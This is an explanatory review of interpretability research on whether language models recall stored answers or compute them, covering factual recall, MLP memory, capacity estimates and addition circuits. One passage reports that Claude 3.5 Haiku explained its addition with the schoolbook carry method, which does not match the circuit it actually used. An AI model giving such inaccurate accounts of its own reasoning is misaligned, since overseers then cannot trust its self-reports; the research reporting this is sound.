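# Do Language Models Compute Answers They Have Not Stored? Recall, Arithmetic and Memory Capacity

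## What it means to store an answer and what it means to compute one

A language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text, can produce the same correct answer by recalling it or by computing it. For example, volume 36 of the scientific journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. A model that completes a citation to that volume with the right year may have stored the volume and year together from other citations. Or it may have stored only that the journal began in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, and calculated the year by adding 36 to 1959.

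There is evidence that at least one model does the addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed this citation using some of the same internal components that it uses for plain sums.

A stored year dates only one volume, while addition also works for volume 37 and the volumes of other journals. If somebody corrects the founding date inside a model, a year that the model computes from it should change too, but a year stored separately will stay the same. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) say the question matters partly because edits to simple facts will not carry through to complex facts that a model has learned redundantly.

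### From text to the next token

Everything a model has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that initially represents the token and its position in the text. The vector then passes through a fixed number of layers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of a citation can pick up something from the journal's name further back. The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Neither part overwrites the vector. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, each component reads it, does its computation and adds the result back in. For an MLP layer, with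 h as the vector, the update is simply

h ← h + MLP(h).

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run of the model, from input to next token.

To work out the year of volume 36, a model has to use attention to bring together the journal's name and the volume number, which sit at different positions, before an MLP layer can combine them. The finite number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass. Because every component adds to the same vector, several mechanisms can contribute to the same answer at once.

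A model can get around the limit on steps by writing intermediate steps down. Each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so if the model first writes "the journal began in 1960", later passes can use that date. These written steps are called a chain of thought. Reasoning that happens inside the forward passes, with no intermediate steps written down, is called latent reasoning. If a model writes only a citation, any reasoning behind it must be latent.

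Understanding what happens inside a forward pass is hard, partly because a single neuron (one unit of an MLP layer) tends to respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training a second network to imitate the MLP layers using many more units, which they call features. They used up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with only about a hundred active at any one position. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6. Researchers choose these names by looking at the texts on which a feature is active, and the names are rough.

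### Two definitions

A stored answer is one the model retrieves as an association learned for that particular question. A computed answer is one the model derives from other stored facts, using an operation that it also applies to other inputs. Changing the model's record of when the journal began would not affect the answer 1995 if that answer is stored, but should shift it by a predictable amount if it is computed. Damaging the operation that computes it should also spoil other answers.

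This report uses "stored" more broadly than many writers use "memorised". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as the near-exact reproduction of a sequence of tokens the model has seen before, which tends to fail when the wording changes much. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, in which a model has learned a document's content and can answer questions about it in quite different words. A stored answer can be either kind. If a model answers 1995 however the question is phrased, it has shown that it holds the fact flexibly, but not that it can add.

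The difference between storing and computing is also one of degree. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers and uses them when it adds 36 and 59. The model recalls the answer to 6+9 but calculates the answer to 36+59, because the stored sum works equally well for 46+29, 16+79 and every other sum whose two numbers end in 6 and 9. There are a hundred such sums with numbers up to 99. A model could also do something in between, such as storing the year of every tenth volume and counting on from there. So the question of whether a model stores or computes only makes sense for a particular answer.

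A model may also both store an answer and compute it. The standard example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a "regurgitating" model could learn to output Austin here without linking Dallas to Texas or Texas to Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku does use Texas as an intermediate step, but Lindsey and colleagues report that this two-step route runs alongside a shortcut. This is not very surprising, because the residual stream adds together the outputs of different parts of the model. For some answers, it therefore makes sense to ask how much each route contributes.

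Researchers have three main ways to tell whether a model stored an answer or computed it. They can test the model on cases that were not in its training data, alter its intermediate values, or compare the number of answers it gets right with the number it has room to store.

### Cases that were absent from training

If a model gives the right answer to a combination that never occurred in its training data, it cannot have stored that answer. This is the most natural test, and it works well for a small model that a researcher has trained from scratch, since the researcher decides what to leave out. But hardly anyone outside the developer can look at the training data of the large models that people use.

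Yang and colleagues built a test set to address this difficulty. Each question requires two facts in sequence, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together, so a model could link them directly without using her birth year, 1984. The researchers could not see the models' training data, so they used six public training corpora, about 4.8 billion documents, as a stand-in. They removed every question whose first item and answer appeared together in any document, which left 7,232 of roughly 100,000 candidates. They also judged that 85% of the questions in an earlier test set allowed this kind of shortcut, which is a reason to be cautious about older results.

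A stand-in corpus can still miss text that the model was trained on. Yang and colleagues checked their filter against Google Search, and strong results on some types of question held up, which is reassuring but not proof. A model can also score by guessing, since "United States" is a likely answer to many questions that ask for a country. They therefore discarded questions that a model could answer without being given the first item.

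The journal would do badly under such a filter, because "Polymer" and "1995" must appear together in a great many documents. Even a perfect filter would leave a gap in the argument. Success on unseen volumes shows that a model can add, but the model may still have stored the year of a much-cited volume and use that instead.

A variant of the test does not require the training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) starts from the finding that models sometimes solve school mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. They may have calculated the answer silently or seen a leaked one, so the paper edits the problems to distinguish the two. If a small edit changes the meaning, a model that computes should change its answer, while one that recalls should tend to repeat the old one. If an edit changes only the wording, a model that computes should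 be unaffected, while one that recalls may fail. Changing the meaning is a much better test, because factual memorisation, as *FictionalQA* describes it, survives rewording, so a model that gives the same answer after a paraphrase could easily be recalling it.

### Changing a value halfway through

A model that computes an answer has to hold the intermediate results. If it arrives at the answer "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, its activations (the values passing through the network during a forward pass) should represent Texas.

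Researchers usually look for that something with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing found many such properties between 2016 and 2019, but cautions that researchers must still consider what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) objects that a probe may reveal a correlation between activations and a property without showing whether the model uses that property in its predictions. For example, the vector for "Dallas" might well carry Texas because Texas is useful for predicting many different words, while the model gets Austin directly from a learned link between the two cities.

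So researchers change the value and see whether the output changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and switched on the California features that they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model's answer became Sacramento. This is persuasive because the new answer is so specific. Damage to a network can produce any number of wrong answers, but a stored link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect the capital of California.

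The main weakness of these experiments is the size of the intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some of the experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiply feature values by as much as 15, and they ask whether the network still works as it normally does in that state. Even a small intervention can move activations outside their normal range. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r, and combine the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point. Each coordinate is normal on its own, but the new point lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Often this does no harm, because later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text and that happens to give the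 answer the researcher hoped for.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four open models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed activity out of its usual range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them. They looked most closely at a method that searches for the direction in the activations that best produces the expected effect. On a task with gendered pronouns, between 81% and 100% of that method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when these were of the kinds that show up in individual units.

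That is a bad result for the search method, though the pathways were artificial. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task when they barred the search from the direction where the real signal seemed to lie. Their check is also unreliable for pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. These results don't settle the Dallas case. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before measuring any effects, so they did not search for a direction that would give Sacramento. But they did choose how strongly to intervene, and some swaps to places other than US states needed a stronger intervention.

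These diagrams have two further limits. Their features belong to the imitation network, which Ameisen and colleagues say may use different mechanisms from the original, so a diagram is only a hypothesis until an intervention in the original model confirms it. Lindsey and colleagues also got satisfying diagrams for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their cases show that a mechanism exists but don't establish how common it is.

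### Counting what a model has room for

The remaining test measures information in bits. One bit is the amount needed to choose between two equally likely options. Suppose a journal volume is equally likely to have come out in any of 128 years. One yes-or-no answer cuts the list to 64, the next cuts it to 32, and after seven answers a single year is left, so identifying the year takes 7 bits (2⁷ = 128). Choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

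Partial knowledge counts too. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define the information that a model holds about some data as the uncertainty that the model removes:

information held = H(X) − H(X | model),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the data X at the outset, and H(X | model) is what remains once the model is available. A model that narrows the year to four equally likely candidates leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, and so holds 5 of the 7.

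A model of a given size can store only a limited number of bits. If it correctly answers more questions than would fit as separate facts, it must be deriving some of the answers from something more compact. Morris and colleagues measured this limit by training models on random strings of tokens. Such strings contain no pattern to discover, so a model must have memorised anything it can predict about them, and the experimenter knows exactly how much information they contain. As the data grow, the amount memorised levels off, and that plateau is the model's capacity. They estimated it at about 3.6 bits per parameter, whereas *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 with random labels, so the limit depends a good deal on the set-up.

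Memorisation is harder to measure in ordinary text, because nobody knows how much of the text is pattern. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. Storing 31 random digits would take about 103 bits, but a model that can do the arithmetic needs almost none, so it would be wrong to count the digits as memorised. The researchers therefore use a second, larger model as a reference and count as memorised by the first only what the reference cannot already predict. But for ordinary text, the reference has trained on a much larger collection that includes the first model's data. If the reference has memorised the digits of 2¹⁰⁰, the method will attribute them to general ability even when both models have stored them.

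The total also doesn't show whether a model has stored a particular answer. A model far too small to hold the year of every volume of every journal might still have room for the years of the most cited volumes, perhaps including volume 36 of *Polymer*.

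## How a model recalls a stored fact

To calculate the year a journal published volume 36, a model still has to recall when the journal began. Researchers have a fairly good outline of how this kind of recall works for simple questions, although later work has complicated it.

A model should complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The company's name takes up more than one token, so attention in the early layers combines information from those tokens at the last one, "Music". Early and middle MLP layers then add many facts about the company to the vector at that position, regardless of which fact the prompt requires, because a token can't draw on later words such as "is owned by". Those words shape the vector at the end of the prompt, and attention in later layers uses that vector to extract "Apple" from the information at "Music".

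*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised version of the middle step, with Michael Jordan as the example. An MLP layer combines the parts of his name into a feature that represents him, and the weights leading out of that feature encode facts about him. When the feature is active, the layer adds those facts to the residual stream. Real models are less neat because they spread each feature over many neurons.

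### Early experiments

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They first ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the vector at every position and layer. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which made "Seattle" less likely. Finally, they kept the noise but restored the original vectors one at a time, measuring how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

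Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of an MLP layer at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer.

Restoring a single vector at layer 15 undid almost half of the damage, but that vector contains everything that earlier layers added, so the result doesn't show which layers were responsible. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the repair while holding the MLP outputs at their damaged values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they had helped only by giving later MLP layers the right input.

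Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information reaches the last position in a question. They took about 1,200 questions that GPT-2 answered correctly and a similar number for GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). They stopped the last position from attending to the subject across a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and the drop came in earlier layers. So the last position seems to pick up what is being asked before it picks up anything about the subject.

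They also examined what the subject's vector contained by converting it into tokens at intermediate layers, using the same step the model applies after its last layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's vector at layer 40 gave "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". To measure this more generally, they calculated the share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling ten early MLP layers in a row reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

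That is good evidence that the MLP layers supply most of this material, but it mixes facts about the subject with loosely related words. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Jakarta".

In the last stage, the model selects the answer. For 68.2% of the questions, at least one attention layer updated the last position with a vector whose top token was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did not simply copy the most prominent token. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer) whose parameters linked the subject to the answer. Attention layers therefore appear to store some facts themselves.

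### What newer models changed

Both studies used GPT models that are now old. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found the pattern from those studies in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, early attention layers mattered more than MLP layers. A DeepSeek model behaved like the Qwen models, but this is weak confirmation because its developers made it from a Qwen model.

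The Qwen result also depends on which of two reasonable tests is used. Restoring the early attention layers had a large effect, but damaging those layers while restoring the rest of the vector made little difference. Choe and colleagues concluded that the second test hadn't suppressed attention enough, which may well be right. When they set the layers' outputs to zero instead, the result was in line with the first test.

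*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) raises a more serious complication. It tests which layers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers sent Merkel's vectors through only a few chosen layers. In the layers between, they substituted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed the skipped layers to recall the fact.

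For most facts, the model needed several layers, often not adjacent. It usually finished processing the fact's subject by the early-middle layers, which agrees with the older studies. Most facts also had at least one backup route through a different set of layers, which was longer and ran deeper than the route the model normally used.

This affects the test of changing a journal's founding date to see whether the year of volume 36 changes too. An edit might change the date on one route but not on another. If the model still answered 1995, it might have stored that year or calculated it from the unedited copy of the founding date.

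### The MLP layer as an associative memory

An associative memory stores pairs of vectors, a key and a value, and returns the value when it receives the key. Here the key represents the subject, and the value is what the layer writes to the residual stream. In its simplest form, the memory is a single matrix W, which is the sum of each value multiplied by its key:

W = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ.

If the memory receives key kᵢ, it returns

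Wkᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢ·kᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(kⱼ·kᵢ).

The first term is the value it should return. The rest is cross-talk, which comes from other keys that overlap with this one.

Suppose the memory stores the founding years of two journals. *Polymer*, which began in 1960, has the key (1, 0), and *Nature*, which began in 1869, has the key (0.6, 0.8). Let the first number in each value stand for 1960 and the second for 1869, so that *Polymer* has the value (1, 0) and *Nature* has (0, 1). The matrix W then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying W by the key for *Polymer* gives (1, 0.6). The number for 1960 is larger by 0.4, so the memory recalls the right year, but the number for 1869 is not zero because the two keys overlap.

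If we add a third journal that also began in 1869, with the key (0.6, −0.8), its key overlaps with the key for *Polymer* by another 0.6. The output becomes (1, 1.2), so the memory gives the wrong year.

An MLP layer can reduce this cross-talk because it has two stages of weights with a non-linear step between them. In Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, the first stage approximately squares each overlap. Each 0.6 becomes 0.36, the output becomes (1, 0.72), and 1960 wins again. They show that if keys and values point evenly in all directions, the gap between the right answer and its closest rival is at least

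1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

where F is the number of facts, d is the length of the vectors, m is the number of hidden units in the layer and C is a constant. Since the number of parameters is proportional to md, the number of facts that fit grows almost in proportion to the size of the layer.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, one can rewrite any MLP layer of the type they study as a memory of this kind. We can't use this result to determine whether a model stores an answer or computes it, because the proof covers both layers that add numbers and layers that hold a list of dates.

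Meng and colleagues tested the memory picture by writing new facts into a model. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, they took the key k* that one MLP layer uses for "Space Needle" and searched for a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris". They then changed the layer's second matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Here Λ is proportional to v* − Wk*, the desired output minus the original output, and C is now a matrix that records how keys overlap in ordinary text. The new matrix returns exactly v* for k* and changes the other pairs as little as possible.

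On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. But retraining one layer on the new fact reached 99.6%, so this result is little evidence for the memory picture. Stronger evidence comes from a harder set of false statements, where the edits carried over to paraphrases and left other facts unchanged, while the rival methods achieved only one or the other.

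Even so, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary for the change or the best place to make it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit may work because it interrupts a step the model needs, wherever the fact is stored.

### Building an MLP that holds facts

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues worked out how to set the weights of an MLP so that it holds any given list of facts, instead of searching for facts in a trained model.

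Their MLP has an encoder, which turns each key into a short code for the right answer, and a decoder, which expands the code into a full-length vector. A short code is enough because the vector only has to match the right value better than any other. The length of the code grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so going from a thousand answers to a million only doubles it. As long as the values don't bunch together too tightly, storing F facts takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the slowest growth any method could achieve.

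MLPs trained in the ordinary way followed the same growth rate but needed only about one-twentieth as many parameters. So an encoder and decoder can explain how the number of facts grows with size, but trained models may well use a more efficient method.

A transformer (the type of network described so far) must also be able to use the facts. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan and colleagues froze an MLP inside a one-layer transformer and trained the rest to find a key among junk tokens and output its value. When they swapped in an MLP that held different facts, the transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, so it was clearly reading them from the MLP. To get this to work, however, they had to make several changes to the transformer, including removing the residual connections. They explain that this forces information to go through the MLP, but it also makes the set-up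 quite unlike a real language model, where every component adds to the residual stream.

They found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP stores and how usable those facts are. They measured usability as the transformer's accuracy divided by the share of the facts that the MLP stores. If the value vectors bunch together, spreading them apart before training lets the MLP store more facts, but the transformer then retrieves a smaller share of the stored facts. The spreading makes the MLP more sensitive, so a small change in its input can produce a large change in its output.

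Dugan and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity disrupts the training of the surrounding transformer. Garcia and colleagues instead emphasise that attention delivers only an approximate key, which gets less accurate as the amount of distracting text grows. In the journal example, 1960 scored 0.28 higher than 1869, which leaves some room for error. If the gap had been 0.01, the memory would still return the right year for a perfect key, but a slightly wrong key could easily change the result. In Garcia and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's accuracy lagged until the gap was well above zero. A model may therefore recall fewer facts from ordinary text than its MLP can return for perfect keys.

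### Recalled years

None of these studies was designed to test dates, but years appear in their results. When Geva and colleagues converted GPT-J's vector for "Chromecast" into tokens, "2016" was among the top results, along with "Google" and "HDMI". Google launched the Chromecast in 2013, so "2016" seems to be a year that often appears near the product's name. A journal's vector might likewise yield several years, and later layers would still have to select the year the journal began.

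A model could represent a recalled year as a label, in which case 1960 would be no more similar to 1961 than to 1869. It could also represent the year as a quantity, with later years lying further along some direction in the vector space. Converting vectors into tokens can reveal only labels, and perhaps only part of one. Geva and colleagues count the first token of an answer as the answer, so if a model split 1960 into "19" and "60", their method would detect only the century.

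To look for a quantity, researchers can train a linear probe, which predicts the year from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true years that the probe accounts for. R² can be high even when the predictions are too inaccurate to use. Suppose the true years are spread evenly over two centuries and the probe's typical error is ten years. The variance of the years is 200²/12, or about 3,333, and the average squared error is 100, so R² is about 0.97. A founding date that is off by ten years is still useless for dating volume 36. The probe could also score fairly well without detecting a founding date at all, by picking up the period in which the journal's field became popular.

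A model may store a year exactly even if a probe can only estimate it. The model could hold the exact year as a label, or keep the last digit in a separate feature that a linear fit misses. If it answers "1960" when asked when *Polymer* began, it has some way to recover the exact year, even if the probe's estimate is imprecise.

Other probes identify the type of fact. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify which relation a sentence expresses, such as "child of". The best probes picked the correct relation out of five about 90% of the time. A probe like this might identify that a sentence calls for a founding date without containing any information about the date itself.

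### How late the fact arrives

A calculation also depends on when the exact year becomes available. The subject's attributes are usually available by the early-middle layers, but only at the subject's last token. The model makes its prediction at the end of the prompt, so attention has to move the fact there, which tends to happen in the later layers. In GPT-2, the attention heads whose parameters linked subjects to answers were mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. If the founding year of *Polymer* reached the end of the citation only at layer 40, the model would have eight layers left to combine it with the volume number.

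## How a model adds two numbers in one forward pass

In a sum such as 36+59, both numbers are in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall a founding date or any other fact about the world. Plain sums are therefore the simplest way to see how a model combines two numbers and how many layers it needs.

### The circuit for 36+59

Ameisen and colleagues traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model works out the answer's approximate size and, separately, its last digit.

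Attention brings information about both numbers to the "=" sign, where the model produces the answer. Some features there respond to the numbers' rough size. They feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Other features respond only to last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The full diagram also has a path of intermediate precision.

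The size features favour all the numbers around 92, while the last-digit features favour 75, 85, 95 and every other number ending in 5. Only 95 gets strong support from both. The size estimate can be quite rough, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and anything between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The model also doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1, because the size estimate covers both whole numbers and so already includes the extra ten from 6+9.

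The researchers call the feature for "6 plus 9" a lookup table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. To find out what such features respond to, they ran the model on 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activity at the "=" sign. They plotted this activity on a square, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. They call this an operand plot, because the numbers in a sum are its operands.

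The pattern in the plot shows what a feature detects. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers produces stripes parallel to a side of the square. A feature for sums near 92 produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum, such as 40+52 and 50+42, lie on the same diagonal. The "6 plus 9" feature produces a grid of evenly spaced points. For two-digit sums, the plot shows every case in which a feature is active, so researchers need much less judgement than usual to name it. The plot does not show what the feature does in other kinds of text, such as journal citations.

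Ameisen and colleagues also suppressed individual features. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 made the later last-digit features less active but hardly changed the size features. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and ends in 8, as the sum of 9 and 9 does. When they instead suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the answer should by the same logic have been 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The two paths therefore seem separate, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact wrong digit.

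In a chat, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for 36+59 and then how it had got the answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools but does not match the circuit. The researchers checked that the model had used the same features in the chat as when given the sum alone. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a different process that gives it no insight into its own method. A model's account of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of whether it computed or recalled an answer.

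### Why the model needs a lookup step

It may seem wasteful to have a feature for 6 plus 9 when the model could go straight from the two numbers to their sum. Ameisen and colleagues show that a single feature can't do this. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose it receives u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, plus a constant c. Then

[u(1) + v(4) + c] + [u(2) + v(3) + c] = [u(1) + v(3) + c] + [u(2) + v(4) + c].

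A feature that detects sums of 5 has to be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so both brackets on the left must be positive. Then at least one bracket on the right must be positive too, so the feature is also active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

A lookup feature avoids the problem because it only has to recognise one pair of digits. For example, it could receive 1 if the first number ends in 6, 1 if the second ends in 9, and a constant of −1.5. The total is 0.5 for 36+59 but −0.5 for 36+58, so only 36+59 activates it. A later feature for "ends in 5" can combine the results for 6+9, 7+8, 1+4 and the other pairs whose sum ends in 5. The model therefore needs at least two successive steps once both numbers have reached the same position.

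### Numbers as positions on circles

A feature for "ends in 6" shows what the model detects, but not how its vectors represent the number 36. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied that representation in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, using three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and looked for regular cycles in its first layer's output vectors. The clearest cycles repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They also included a cycle of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because they expected it in a base-ten number system.

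A cycle of 10 is like a dial with ten evenly spaced positions. The numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a position because they all leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 10. On a cycle of 2, a number's position depends only on whether it is even or odd.

To add two numbers on a dial, we add their angles. On the dial of 10, each step is 36°, so 36 sits at six steps, or 216°, and 59 sits at nine steps, or 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. That is five steps, so the answer ends in 5. The other dials work in the same way:

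| Length of cycle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

A model's vectors would hold the coordinates of these positions instead of the angles, so it can't simply add them. If x and y are the two angles, the coordinates of the sum are

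cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

On the dial of 10, 36 has the coordinates (−0.809, −0.588) and 59 has (0.809, −0.588). The first coordinate of the sum is (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588), which is −1. The second is (−0.588)(0.809) + (−0.809)(−0.588), which is 0. The point (−1, 0) lies at 180°, which again gives a last digit of 5.

The dial of 100 gives the whole answer for sums up to 99, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbours on the dial of 10 are 36° apart, so the same error in angle is less likely to change the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles for longer cycles were larger, so this advantage is smaller than the angles suggest. For a sum above 99, such as 76+59, the dial of 100 shows only 35. The vectors also have a part that grows steadily with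 the number, and this could supply the missing hundred.

A circle combined with a steady climb makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the representation a generalised helix. It has four circles with two coordinates each, plus one coordinate for the climb, so it describes a number with nine values, compared with the 4,096 in each of GPT-J's vectors.

### Testing the circles

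To test whether the models use these nine values, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with one for the right number, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. At the best layer, the score rose by 8.34 with the complete vector and by 7.21 with a vector rebuilt from the helix alone. It rose by 6.13 with a vector compressed to nine values by principal component analysis, a standard method, and by only 3.09 with a polynomial of the same size.

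Nine values can fit many patterns, so the researchers also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order. That version had no real effect on the answer. Removing the correctly ordered helix from the vectors hurt the model about as much as removing the vectors themselves. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses the information in the helix to add. For some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5, the helix did worse than the standard compression, so the vectors probably contain some information about numbers that the helix misses.

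Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. A number that reached the last position after layer 18 would probably be too late for the layers that build the sum.

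Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from research on small networks trained to add remainders. The important step, in which the model turns two helices into a third, is also the least certain. They suspect that the MLP layers use the trigonometric formulas above, but they could not isolate that calculation in the model. They showed that the helix for the sum appears and that the model relies on it, but not that the model produces it by rotation.

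"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also allows that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, so the account is weakest for the most accurate of the three models. Llama got 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

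Levy and Geva (2024) propose in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models represent a number digit by digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe that work as modelling numbers on a circle in base 10, and say it offers limited evidence from interventions. The two proposals are close, since a number's position on a circle that repeats every 10 encodes its last digit.

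They differ more in how they handle the tens. If a model represented the tens digit separately, it would add 3 and 5 to get 8, then have to carry the 1 from 6 + 9. On a dial of 100, the carry happens automatically, because 36 and 59 are already past the positions for 30 and 50. The rough size path in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more like the dial of 100 in this respect.

All these results come from models that treat a number such as 36 as one token. GPT-J does this for numbers up to 361 and Llama3.1-8B for numbers up to 999. Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, so it must first combine the digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect it to need extra steps.

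### A collection of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that the models combine many simple rules, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics", rather than using a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

The researchers first looked for the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. They replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. A few attention heads and most of the MLP layers mattered. When they replaced the activity of everything else with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how highly it scored the right answer. In the middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%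 of each layer, were enough.

They then plotted which pairs of numbers activated each of these neurons, an idea Ameisen and colleagues later borrowed for their operand plots. For 226−68, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results from 150 to 180, which leaves 31 possible answers. If another neuron responded to answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would remain, and a few more such rules could narrow the answer to 158. Some neurons respond to just one of the two numbers, for instance when it is even, and pass that information to later layers.

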